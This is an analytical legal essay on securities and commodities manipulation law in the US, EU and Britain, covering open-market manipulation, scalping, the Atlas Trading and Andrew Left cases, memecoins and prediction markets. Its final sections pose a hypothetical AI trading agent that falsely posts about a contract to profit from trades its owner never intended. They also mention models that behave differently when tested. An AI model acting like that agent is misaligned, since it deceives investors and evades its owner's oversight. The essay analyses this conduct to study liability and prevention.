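| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(1) | Trades with no real change of owner, or matched buy and sell orders | Purpose of creating a false appearance of activity |
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves the price or creates active trading | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(4) | A buyer or seller makes a false or misleading statement about a material fact | Purpose of inducing trades, plus knowledge or reasonable grounds to believe the statement was false |
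| Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Fraud or manipulation in connection with buying or selling a security | Scienter |
| Securities Act, section 17(a) | Fraud in offering or selling a security | Scienter for schemes; negligence is enough for misleading statements and deceptive practices |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1), and Rule 180.1 | Fraud or manipulation involving swaps, futures or commodities | Intent or recklessness |

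A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Scienter is the guilty state of mind (intent or, in many US cases, recklessness) that fraud law requires.

Section 9(a), in the U.S. Code's *Manipulation of security prices*, prohibits specific practices. Its first clause covers wash trading, which Zhou and colleagues' simulated agent used. Another clause applies to dealers and sellers who, in the ordinary course of business, spread information that someone is about to push a price up, even if the information is true.

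Congress last amended section 9 in 2010, when it extended these bans to shares that don't trade on an exchange, including many of the smallest shares and those whose prices are easiest to move. Under section 9, investors who bought or sold at a manipulated price can also sue anyone who wilfully took part in the manipulation.

Rule 10b-5 is much broader. The rule, titled *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and any practice that operates as a fraud. It also covers half-truths, statements that mislead because of what the speaker left out. Private investors who sue under the rule have to prove that they relied on the deception and lost money because of it, but the SEC doesn't have to. According to the law firm Rahman Ravelli, an individual who wilfully violates the Exchange Act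 faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

Section 17(a) of the Securities Act overlaps with Rule 10b-5 but applies only to people who offer or sell securities. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC need only prove negligence under parts of Section 17(a). Section 17(b) requires anyone a company pays to praise its shares to disclose the payment and the amount, even if all the praise is true.

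The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) closely modeled its 2011 Rule 180.1 on Rule 10b-5. The rule covers futures, swaps and ordinary sales of commodities, which US courts have held to include bitcoin. A separate ban covers both price manipulation, which requires proof that the trader intended to create an artificial price and succeeded, and attempted manipulation, which doesn't require success. The Commodity Exchange Act has no close equivalent of section 9(a)(2), which focuses on inducing others to trade.

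### The EU and British rules

Article 15 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) bans market manipulation and attempted manipulation, and Article 12 defines the term. The definition covers trades, orders and other behaviour that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Traders have a defence if they acted for legitimate reasons and followed a practice that the national regulator has accepted.

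Article 12 also covers any deception likely to affect a price. People who spread false or misleading information, including rumours, break the rule if they knew or ought to have known it was false.

Most of these prohibitions do not require intent. A regulator can fine someone for trades that sent a misleading signal without proving that the person meant to mislead anyone. A separate EU directive requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime when it is intentional.

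Article 12 then gives examples. One is placing orders that create a misleading signal, in particular by starting or strengthening a trend. This example expressly covers algorithmic trading. Another is taking a position in a share, using access to the media to voice an opinion about it, and profiting from the opinion's effect on the price without having properly disclosed the conflict of interest. The EU's Listing Act of 2024 changed MAR's rules on company disclosure, some of them from June 2026, but did not change this definition.

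Britain kept a copy of MAR when it left the EU, so its civil rules are nearly the same as the EU's. In *Winterflood Securities v Financial Services Authority* (2010), decided under the rules that came before MAR, the Court of Appeal held that market abuse did not require an intention to mislead.

British criminal law is narrower. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to induce people to invest by knowingly or recklessly making misleading statements, or by dishonestly concealing material facts. Section 90 covers intentionally creating a misleading impression of a market, price or value. This is a crime if the person intends to induce others to trade, or if they intend to make a gain and know or don't care that the impression is misleading. Someone accused of inducing trades has a defence if they reasonably believed the impression was not misleading. Both offences carry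 a maximum sentence of ten years.

### Five cases on one share

Suppose again that Tellwick's shares are worth about $10. Five people make money from the crowd around the company.

| What the person does | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the share at $13 on a rumour, sells short and says nothing | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Buys heavily at $10 to start a rise, then sells to trend followers at $13 | Illegal if the purpose can be proved, though courts disagree about real trades | Probably illegal, even without proof of intent | Probably illegal; a crime if the misleading impression was intentional |
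| Owns shares, posts a sincere opinion that they are worth $15 without mentioning the holding, then sells into the rise | Depends on what the post implied about the author | Illegal | Illegal; a crime only if the concealment was dishonest |
| Owns shares, invents a contract with a large manufacturer, then sells | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal and a crime |
| Owns shares, praises them through 200 accounts posing as separate investors, then sells | Probably illegal | Illegal | Illegal and probably a crime |

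The short seller does not break the law, because none of these legal systems requires traders to point out one another's mistakes. Selling 1,000 shares may lower the price, but the seller wants to profit as the price falls towards the shares' value, not to trick others into selling. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), a federal judge in New York rejected a manipulation case against a trading firm that had understood a contract better than its counterparties. The judge wrote that it was not illegal to be smarter than them.

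Liability is clearest for the person who invents the contract. The laws differ more on someone who reposts the claim without checking it. If that person also owns Tellwick shares and sells them, an EU regulator needs to show only that they ought to have known the claim was false. In the US, Rule 10b-5 requires at least recklessness, but section 17(a) can cover a careless seller, and section 9(a)(4) can cover a seller who had reasonable grounds to doubt the claim and wanted others to buy. The British criminal offence requires knowledge, recklessness or dishonesty.

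The 200 accounts are more interesting because every post might be a harmless opinion. Together, the posts deceive readers about how many investors hold that opinion and whether they have shares to sell, even though "I love this company" isn't a false statement about Tellwick. Article 12's ban on any form of deception and section 90's ban on creating a misleading impression both fit this well.

If one seller posts as 200 enthusiasts, the natural charge in the US is a scheme to defraud under Rule 10b-5. Section 9(a)(1) mentions a false appearance of activity, but it applies only to trades and orders, not posts. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable investor would care that the posts all came from one seller. That should not be difficult if they made up most of what anyone had written about the company.

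### Real trades with a forbidden purpose

The person who buys at $10 to attract followers is the hardest case for manipulation law. The purchases are real, unlike wash trades and spoofed orders, and the buyer loses money if no one follows.

Read literally, section 9(a)(2) prohibits a series of trades that raises the price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy. But large purchases generally raise the price, and most buyers hope that others will follow, so only purpose separates the offence from ordinary trading. Lawyers call manipulation through such trades open-market manipulation, and US courts disagree about whether purpose alone makes the trading illegal.

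The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia has gone furthest in treating real trades as manipulation. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), brokerage executives had supported the price of a newly issued stock by keeping their bids high and buying up unwanted shares. They argued that this was not manipulation because the bids and trades were real. The court upheld the SEC's finding of manipulation, reasoning that Congress had made some trading illegal solely because of its purpose.

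A federal court in New York took a similar view in *SEC v. Masri* (2007), but it required the SEC to show that the trader would not have made the trade without the manipulative purpose. An investor who wants Tellwick shares anyway, and is also pleased that buying them will attract attention, would not be liable under that test.

Courts on the other side look for something deceptive besides the motive. One morning in 1985, John Mulheren bought 75,000 shares of the conglomerate Gulf & Western, and the price rose to $45, the price at which the speculator Ivan Boesky wanted to sell a large holding. A jury convicted Mulheren, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mulheren* (1991). The court had misgivings about the government's theory but assumed for the sake of argument that it was valid, and found too little evidence that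 Mulheren's only aim had been to raise the price.

In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), a lender sold a borrower's shares short while holding notes that would convert into more shares if the price fell. The Third Circuit held that this was not manipulation, because the lender had not fed false information into the market or created a false impression of supply and demand.

The Second Circuit has since moved some way towards the other view. In *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007), it acknowledged that in some cases only the trader's state of mind separates manipulation from legitimate trading. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), it allowed a claim based on real trades to proceed, although the investors also alleged misleading statements. In 2025 it upheld the conviction under commodities law of Neil Phillips, a hedge fund manager who sold hundreds of millions of dollars for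 South African rand to push the exchange rate past the level at which an option paid $20 million.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to. When the government won, the trader usually had a reason to want a particular price beyond hoping to sell for more, such as an option that paid out or a stock offering to protect. The person buying Tellwick has no such reason and can profit only from the followers. That fits section 9(a)(2) better than the Phillips case would, but it leaves much less evidence of what the buyer wanted.

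Suppose the buyer takes 600 shares at once from the order book described earlier and pays $6,035. Someone who waited for more sellers at $10.00 would have paid $6,000. Paying the extra $35 suggests that the buyer wanted the price to move, but an investor hurrying to act on a good rumour would do the same. In practice, convictions tend to depend on messages in which traders explain what they are doing.

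If a trader's purpose alone can make a real trade illegal, two people can place identical orders and only one of them commits a crime, and honest traders may avoid large orders that somebody could misread. But requiring more than purpose lets a trader deliberately start a false trend as long as the trades are real. The second risk seems greater in small companies' shares, where the strategy is most likely to work.

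The speculators in De Long and colleagues' model would probably not be liable under either view, because section 9(a)(2) requires the purpose of inducing others to trade, and they only predict that the followers will buy.

EU law avoids much of this argument because an order that starts a trend can be manipulation if it creates a misleading signal, whatever the buyer intended. In *IMC Securities* (2011), decided under an earlier directive with similar wording, the EU's Court of Justice held that a price can be artificial even if it doesn't last. But a regulator still has to explain why a real purchase was misleading. The usual explanation is that the buyer didn't really want the shares, so the buyer's purpose still matters as evidence.

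### Sincere opinions and hidden positions

US law has treated hiding some trading positions as fraud for decades. According to the New York Law Journal's *Your Word Is Your Bond* (2026), the Supreme Court held in 1963 that an investment adviser defrauded clients by buying a stock, recommending it and selling it as the price rose, even if the recommendation was sincere. This practice is called scalping. In 1979, a federal appeals court extended the principle to a newspaper columnist who was not an investment adviser.

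In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements. The omission has to turn something the person did say into a half-truth. Whether the sincere Tellwick post is illegal in the US therefore depends on what it implied. "Worth $15" is a claim about the company, while "I'm holding until $15" is also a claim about the author's plans, which is false if the author plans to sell at $12 that afternoon.

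Courts have recently been willing to find that a statement is a half-truth, meaning that it misleads by what it omits. The New York Law Journal describes the case of Steven Gallagher, who made over $2.6 million in profit by promoting the shares of more than 30 tiny companies on Twitter while selling them. The judge reasoned that Gallagher took on a duty to disclose his selling when he chose to tweet about stocks he owned. A civil jury found him liable in September 2025, and the judge refused a new trial the following June.

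Also in June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, who published stock research as Citron Research, of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 counts of securities fraud. In one example from the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, Left tweeted in November 2018 that Citron was buying Nvidia, then trading at about $144, and expected it to reach $165 before $120. Within two hours, he had sold everything he had bought before the tweet, at around $150, for a profit of at least $960,000.

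Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that the government's case did not rely on Left's reports being untrue. The jury acquitted Left of four counts involving particular companies, so it evidently didn't treat every quick sale after a post as fraud.

Left had included a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. In Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, a newsletter writer who attended most of the trial recalls prosecutors answering that someone who knows they will trade should not write that they may. The judge told jurors they could consider whether Left should have disclosed a plan to close his positions. Carson Block, who runs the research firm Muddy Waters, objects that this applies a rule from *Omnicare*, a Supreme Court case about companies' registration statements,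 to someone who owed readers no such duty.

Block has a point that the rule came from *Omnicare*, which was about opinions a company gives when it sells its own shares. Investors have good reason to expect more care there than in a tweet. But the idea that an opinion can mislead by implying a false fact is much older than that case and not limited to companies. "Citron buys" seems to imply that Citron isn't about to sell. Left has announced an appeal, which may settle how far the idea extends.

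He has also called the case important to free speech, according to Semafor's *Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*. The First Amendment protects opinions about companies, even harsh or mistaken ones, but not fraud. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of general investment newsletters don't have to register as advisers. Under these rules, a trader can publish a one-sided report and profit from it, as long as what the report implies about the trader is true.

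Disclosure takes little effort, and short sellers have already adapted theirs. Institutional Investor reports that Muddy Waters used to warn readers that it would begin closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, and now adds "possibly all".

EU law applies more directly to the Tellwick post because the author owned shares, used the media to praise them, failed to disclose the holding and profited from the rise. Whether the opinion was sincere, and what it implied about the author, doesn't matter. This example in Article 12 may not apply to someone who hasn't sold, since they haven't yet profited from the effect, but a separate duty to disclose interests covers people who publish investment recommendations. MAR also allows for press freedom when regulators assess false information in journalism, unless the journalist profits from it or means to mislead the market.

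### The Atlas Trading prosecution

*United States v. Constantinescu*, usually called the Atlas Trading case after the defendants' trading forum, is the best test so far of how US criminal law treats social media promotion. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal*, the defendants had nearly 2 million followers between them, and the forum had more than 250,000 members on Discord. Prosecutors allege that the defendants made about $114 million by buying shares, promoting them while implying that they were holding on for further gains, and secretly selling.

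A grand jury indicted eight people in December 2022, and one of them, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty the following March. Prosecutors charged them under a securities fraud statute in Title 18, the federal criminal code, rather than under section 10(b). That choice nearly ended the case because courts read the Title 18 statute as requiring a scheme to obtain money or property from the victims, which section 10(b) does not require.

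In March 2024, Judge Andrew Hanen dismissed the indictment. The Supreme Court had held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of information useful for economic decisions is not, on its own, taking their property. By Hanen's reasoning, a follower who paid the market price of $13 for a Tellwick share would have gotten what they paid for and lost only accurate information about the promoters' plans.

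This reasoning relies on the market price as a neutral measure of what the follower received, but the false posts in a successful pump and dump help set that price. Hanen did accept that the indictment alleged deception.

The Supreme Court then held in *Kousisis v. United States* in May 2025 that fraud is complete once a material lie has induced a person to hand over money, even if the liar didn't mean to leave them worse off. On 2 October 2025, the Fifth Circuit applied this to Atlas Trading and reinstated the charges. Casemine's *Fraudulent Inducement, Not Right-to-Control* explains that prosecutors don't have to show that the followers lost as much as the defendants gained, or that the defendants intended any net loss.

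The law firm Quinn Emanuel criticises the decision for not explaining how courts should identify the object of a scheme. Nearly every fraudster wants money in the end, including the developers in *Ciminelli*, so a court can often describe the same scheme as taking either money or information. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help promoters much, since their followers did hand over money.

The case still had no trial date in April 2026, according to *Case Status*, on a website run by Matlock, one of the defendants. The website also reports that Hanen withdrew after the appeal and Judge Alfred Bennett took over. Matlock denies the charges. He argues that the indictment identifies no false statement about any company, only comments like "holding" and "adding" and hopes about the price. He also argues that a commentator's plans to sell can't be material because they don't change what the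 company is worth.

The Fifth Circuit didn't decide whether any statement was false or material. But the claim that only statements about the company count is hard to reconcile with the older scalping cases, and the jury in Left's trial convicted on statements about the speaker's own trading. The vagueness of a comment like "swinging" is a better argument for the defence than that claim, because a jury might doubt that anyone would treat the comment as a promise to hold. The New York Law Journal calls the question of whether buyers in an anonymous market can be fraud victims "closed". That may be slightly premature, since *Kousisis* was about a government contract between two parties and Left's appeal is still to come.

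### Memecoins

In February 2025, SEC staff took the view that a typical memecoin is not a security, so section 9(a) and Rule 10b-5 don't protect its buyers. Someone who lies to sell one can still be prosecuted for wire fraud, another Title 18 offence, which covers any scheme to obtain money by false statements. *Kousisis* applies to wire fraud too. The CFTC can also use Rule 180.1, and in 2021 it sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee over an alleged pump and dump in several tokens.

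The larger gap is in manipulation by trading alone. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token on the crypto platform Mango Markets more than tenfold and used the inflated position to withdraw about $110 million of other people's assets. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 a federal judge acquitted him of wire fraud because he had told the platform nothing false, and vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. Someone who buys a memecoin to attract trend followers also makes no false statement, and section 9(a)(2) can't be used against them.

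Title VI of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has covered much of this area since 30 December 2024. Article 91 largely copies MAR, including the example about voicing an opinion while hiding a position. It applies to tokens that an EU trading platform has admitted or been asked to admit, wherever the trades take place. It may not cover a new memecoin that trades only on a decentralised exchange, where software matches buyers and sellers without a company in charge.

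British market abuse rules don't yet apply to most crypto tokens. A new regime that covers them is due to start in October 2027. Until then, someone who lies to sell a memecoin can be prosecuted under the Fraud Act 2006, but someone who hides a position or buys to start a trend is much harder to prosecute.

### Prediction markets

A contract on a prediction market pays a fixed amount, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A price of 62 cents on a $1 contract therefore suggests a 62% chance. Crowd sentiment can distort these prices much as it distorts share prices, and a trader could exploit, enlarge or create the mispricing in the same ways. The price eventually corrects when the outcome is known, so a manipulator has to sell before then.

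On exchanges that the CFTC regulates, Rule 180.1 should cover someone who buys a contract and then publishes a false report about the event. It is less clear that the law covers someone who buys to attract followers, because commodities law has no equivalent of the inducement offence in section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act. Prosecutors would have to prove a deceptive device or an intent to create an artificial price, and it is hard to call a price artificial when nobody knows the event's true probability.

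A trader may also want to move a contract's price for reasons other than profiting from it. Spending $50,000 to make a candidate look like the favourite could be worthwhile if news reports treat the price as a forecast. The loss on the contracts would then be a form of advertising, which a law aimed at protecting other traders is poorly suited to address.

Courts have barely begun to apply these rules. *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial* (Bishop, 2026) describes a "novel" prosecution of a US soldier accused of using inside knowledge to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The trial is set for December 2026, but the case is about insider trading and won't decide what counts as manipulation.

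In Britain, regulators usually treat prediction-market contracts as bets, so cheating is an offence under the Gambling Act 2005, but the UK Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) generally doesn't apply. EU MAR applies only if the contract counts as a financial instrument and is linked to an EU trading venue. Spreading a false rumour about an election could therefore be market manipulation on one platform and fall under gambling law on another.

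## Responsibility when no human intended the manipulation

Suppose a customer connects a trading agent to a brokerage account and a social media account and tells it only to make as much money as possible. The developer trained the agent to make trading profits. The agent buys 1,000 Tellwick shares at about $10, falsely posts that a large manufacturer has signed a contract with the company, and sells at about $13. The $3,000 profit comes from people who believed the post. The customer never suggested lying and learns about the post only when one of them complains.

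If the owner had written the post, this would be an ordinary pump and dump. The false claim and the losses are the same here, but no person meant to mislead anyone. The case is still hypothetical. The closest experiment, Byrd's test of a profit-only trader, gave only weak evidence that the trader had learned to mislead.

### What each party knew and controlled

Besides the owner, three companies were involved: the broker that carried the orders, the developer that built the agent, and the model provider that supplied its LLM.

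| | Knew | Could have found out | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The goal, and that the agent could both trade and post | What the agent was posting | The goal, the money and the agent's access to each account |
| Broker | The orders and holdings | That a false story about Tellwick appeared between the purchase and the sale | Whether the orders went any further |
| Agent developer | That the training rewarded profit and nothing else | Whether the agent lied for profit in a simulated market | The reward, the tools and any built-in limits |
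| Model provider | How the model behaved in general tests | What the agent wrote, if the model ran on the provider's servers | The model's training and, for hosted models, access to it |

No single party knew all the facts. The broker saw the trades but had no obvious reason to connect them with a social media account. The model provider might have had the text of the lie without knowing that it was false or that the agent held the shares. US courts are generally reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees of one company knew, and they would presumably be even more reluctant to combine the knowledge of four separate parties.

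The owner was in the best position to notice the lie, but the developer could more easily have prevented it. Few customers could predict what an agent has learned from being trained on profits, while a developer can test for this before selling the agent. A professional firm that builds its own agents is both owner and developer, so it would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

### How the legal tests treat the case

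If the law requires intent, the owner is not liable. Wanting a profit is different from wanting to deceive people, and the owner didn't know about the post when the agent published it.

Recklessness is a more promising basis for a US fraud case. Courts usually define it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, where the person knew of the danger or it was too obvious to miss. This lets the SEC focus on the decision to let the agent run instead of on the agent's post. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) calls this kind of blame "deployment-based culpability".

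On the facts so far, the owner was careless but perhaps not reckless. Recklessness would be much easier to prove if the agent had posted about an invented contract for another company a month earlier, and the owner had read that post and left the agent running. It would also be much easier to prove against a developer who had watched the agent lie in tests and sold it anyway.

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is the person with ultimate authority over it. This test is hard to apply to a post written by a trading agent. The agent's owner could have deleted the post but didn't choose its words, and the software that chose them is not a legal person. A court might well treat the owner as the maker because the post came from the owner's account, but this is open to argument.

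Negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. Under part of section 17(a), the SEC could argue that the owner carelessly obtained money from buyers through a false statement. A careful person might have kept the agent from posting, or at least read what it posted. But buyers generally can't sue under section 17(a), so a negligence case might lead to a penalty without compensating them.

The EU's administrative rules cover the case more easily because most of them concern the conduct's effect on the market. A regulator could treat the purchase, post and sale together as behaviour that sent a misleading signal about Tellwick, and the trades took place in the owner's name. To use the ban on spreading false information instead, the regulator would have to show that the owner ought to have known the claim was false. Individuals can be fined up to €5 million, and member states may set a higher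 maximum.

Making a breach easier to prove doesn't guarantee better deterrence. *AI trading and the limits of the EU MAR enforcement regime* argues that the current rules can fail to make wrongdoers bear the costs of manipulation by AI. A fine can't deter the agent, and it can deter the owner only if the owner realises beforehand that the agent might lie. For owners who have never considered this, the first few fines would probably serve mainly to publicise the risk.

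Euronews (2025) describes a harder case, in which hundreds of AI-run profiles amplify news about certain companies and an investor's automated adviser profits by coordinating with them. The news may be true, and the investor may know nothing about the scheme. Even under an effect-based rule, holding the investor responsible for what the profiles did would require a reason beyond the investor's profit.

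### Joe Hall's argument and the reply

Joe Hall, a partner at the US law firm Davis Polk, wrote a five-part series on these problems for the legal news service Law360. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes the June article on manipulation, in which Hall argues that the doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". An AI agent challenges that assumption because it can mislead the market without anyone intending it. Davis Polk reports that in another article in the series, Hall argues more broadly that securities law depends on identifying who decided what, and why. Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to work out the rules through enforcement cases, as they did with crypto.

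The reply is that US law already covers careless deployment. The decision to release an agent can count as reckless, and regulated firms have supervisory duties that don't depend on intent. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) presented much of this argument before Hall's series appeared. It notes that the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, consider firms' obligations unchanged by the use of generative AI.

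It is harder to call a danger unforeseeable after regulators have publicly warned about it. In December 2025, FINRA warned that poorly designed reward functions could lead agents to make decisions that harm investors or markets. A brokerage firm that later trained an agent on profit alone would struggle to claim that nobody had thought of the risk.

But the reply works less well when the firm did take care. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical small trading firm that programs its agent not to break securities law. Without the firm's knowledge, the agent has learned from a version of the US Code from before Congress expressly banned spoofing in 2010, and it begins to spoof. The firm may have been negligent in not checking what the agent learned from, but it would be hard to call it reckless.

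Hall is therefore right that some harmful manipulation could fall outside fraud law, though a regulator could still punish a firm for poor controls. But the people who bought Tellwick at $13 generally can't sue over a broker's control failures, and the owner, who is not a regulated firm, has no supervision duties to breach.

### Firms' duties to control their software

The EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to prevent their systems from being a means of market abuse. Its detailed rules require a firm to test an algorithm before using or substantially updating it, and to make sure it doesn't behave in unintended ways. The firm must also be able to cancel all its open orders at once. These rules fit the Tellwick case well because they make the firm responsible for behaviour it didn't intend. They are harder to apply to an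 agent that keeps learning, since it may be unclear when many small changes amount to a substantial update.

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule applies to brokers that send orders, including their customers' orders, to an exchange or similar trading system. These brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders, enforce credit limits and prevent orders that would break regulatory requirements. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC still fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

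The broker is responsible even when the software belongs to someone else. In 2014, Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million after the SEC accused it of letting customers send orders through trading platforms that Wedbush did not control.

FINRA adds a general duty to supervise the firm's business and staff. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's latest guidance, published on 7 December, suggests keeping AI agents away from trading, payment and account-modification systems, keeping detailed activity logs, and establishing clear authority to shut an agent down. These are suggested practices for brokerage firms, not rules for their customers. Several of those firms now offer products designed to give agents access to trading, which is at odds with the guidance.

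### Whether the duties reach a customer's own agent

Existing duties cover a customer's orders better than they cover the customer's agent. Under the market access rule, a broker remains responsible for checking orders even if it calls the software a third-party tool. But many retail brokers pass most of their orders to wholesale trading firms, so the firm that sends an order to an exchange may never have dealt with the agent's owner. The rule also doesn't require anyone to read the agent's posts, and without them an order to sell 1,000 Tellwick shares would look normal.

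FINRA's supervision rules mainly concern a broker's own staff and business, so they don't clearly cover software that a customer has connected. In the EU, a retail customer is not an investment firm and has no duty under MiFID II to test an algorithm. Firms must make extra checks on clients with direct electronic access to a market, but this requirement generally doesn't cover ordinary online brokerage.

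On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents. They asked whether a customer's use of a third-party agent changes the broker's obligations, what liability the agent's developer bears, and when a developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on social media rumours, and whether it needed more authority from Congress.

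The letter also noted brokers' warnings that agents may misinterpret instructions and behave unexpectedly. An owner who has accepted such a warning will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to misbehave, although a general warning about errors is very different from a warning about fraud.

The members asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August. It suggests the silence is routine, because agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never.

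SEC chairman Paul Atkins came closest to an answer in a speech in May, before the letter, when he said that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. According to elmerdata.ai, this settles the easy case, in which a broker supplies the agent. It leaves unclear who deployed an agent when a developer built it, a customer connected it and a broker gave it access. The principle should apply more readily to the agents that Robinhood put inside its own app in September, although those run on other companies' models.

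Atkins has reasons not to rush new rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he recalled that the SEC let electronic trading systems develop in the 1990s, with case-by-case guidance, before it wrote rules for them. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* lists his possible subjects for new rules, including how the broker-dealer definitions treat software-based trading interfaces. Waiting avoids rules that fit the technology badly, but it also lets companies allocate responsibility in the meantime through terms of service that customers have no say in.

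### Proposals to make someone liable

The most direct answer to Hall's problem is to attribute the agent's conduct to whoever deployed it. The *FAIRR Act* (2023), a US bill that never became law, would have done this for all federal securities law. It would have treated anyone who directly or indirectly deployed an AI model as having the required state of mind for whatever the model did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The bill would also have stopped developers from making customers waive civil claims over design defects that led to securities violations.

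In the Tellwick case, the SEC would no longer have to prove what the owner knew. The argument would be about whether the owner took reasonable steps, such as reading the posts or blocking access to the social media account. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* explores a similar "compliance by design" defence for people and firms whose AI trades on inside information.

The 2023 wording would treat carelessness as fraud. An owner who failed to take reasonable steps was negligent, but the law would deem that owner to have intended a deception. This is hard to defend when the penalties can include prison. The phrase "directly or indirectly" could also cover the owner, the broker and the developer at once without specifying how to divide the blame.

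Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy reintroduced the bill on 6 August as the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026). The new version seems milder, based on PolicyRisk's summary, *FAIRR Act*. The summary describes SEC rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight, and a clause confirming that using AI does not excuse breaking securities law. The rules would cover brokers, dealers and companies that issue securities, among others, but the summary doesn't list ordinary customers.

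Strict liability makes someone pay for the harm however careful they were. The advantage is that nobody has to reconstruct what an agent was doing or what its owner believed. But the owner may not be able to pay. Craig's false tweets cost investors an estimated $1.5 million, while the average Robinhood agent account recently held about $1,700. That entire account would cover about 0.1% of such a loss.

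Companies have more money than individuals to pay damages. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the companies involved, so an injured person could recover the full amount from any one of them. But US product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses, so the bill may not help someone who overpaid for a share. The bill would also put pressure on model providers, who often know the least about what an agent owns.

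### Proposals to prevent the manipulation

Regulators could require developers to test trading agents before selling them, for example in a simulated market where false claims are profitable. However, if an agent rarely makes such claims, passing the test would be weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose an agent posts a false claim in one trading session out of 1,000. The chance that it posts none in 500 test sessions is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If 150,000 customers then each ran the agent for one session a day, it would post about 150 false claims daily.

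In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier notes that some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes passing a test less reassuring even for common behaviour. People can also avoid the tests. The Cato Institute's *AI Will Revolutionise Financial Advice* objects to registering every model that could give investment advice, because openly available models would turn this into "whack-a-mole". The same objection applies to testing trading agents, although brokers could at least refuse connections from untested ones.

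A simpler rule would forbid an agent that trades from posting about the assets it trades. It would have prevented the Tellwick scheme without anyone having to understand the agent. But an owner could run one agent that trades and another that posts, and the two could share information or learn to respond to each other. Extending the ban to everything the owner controls would restrict honest investors who use software to help them write about shares they own. A better starting point would be to keep posting switched off by default. This wouldn't stop determined manipulators, but they are not the problem here, since they have the intent that fraud law requires.

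Brunnermeier proposes changing what the agent wants. Developers would leave its objective deliberately incomplete, so that it treats its instructions and rewards as evidence about what people want and not as a full description. Such an agent has a reason to let people overrule it, as Hadfield-Menell and others showed in 2017. Let U be the value of an action to a person, which the agent doesn't know. If the person would block every harmful action and allow every useful one, then asking first is worth

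E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where the right-hand side is the better of acting without asking and doing nothing.

Suppose the Tellwick agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner would value the post at $2,000 and a 20% chance that the owner would consider it a $6,000 loss. Posting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 6,000 = $400. Asking first raises that to 0.8 × 2,000 = $1,600, because the owner would stop the post in the bad case. An agent that was certain of the owner's approval would expect $2,000 either way and have no reason to ask.

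Owner approval would also solve much of the legal problem, since an owner who approves a false post knows about it. But the owner has to recognise that the post is false, and Brunnermeier warns that people who must approve too many actions start approving everything. A dishonest owner would approve a post they knew was false. Brunnermeier therefore wants agents in finance to infer the preferences of regulators and central banks from their behaviour.

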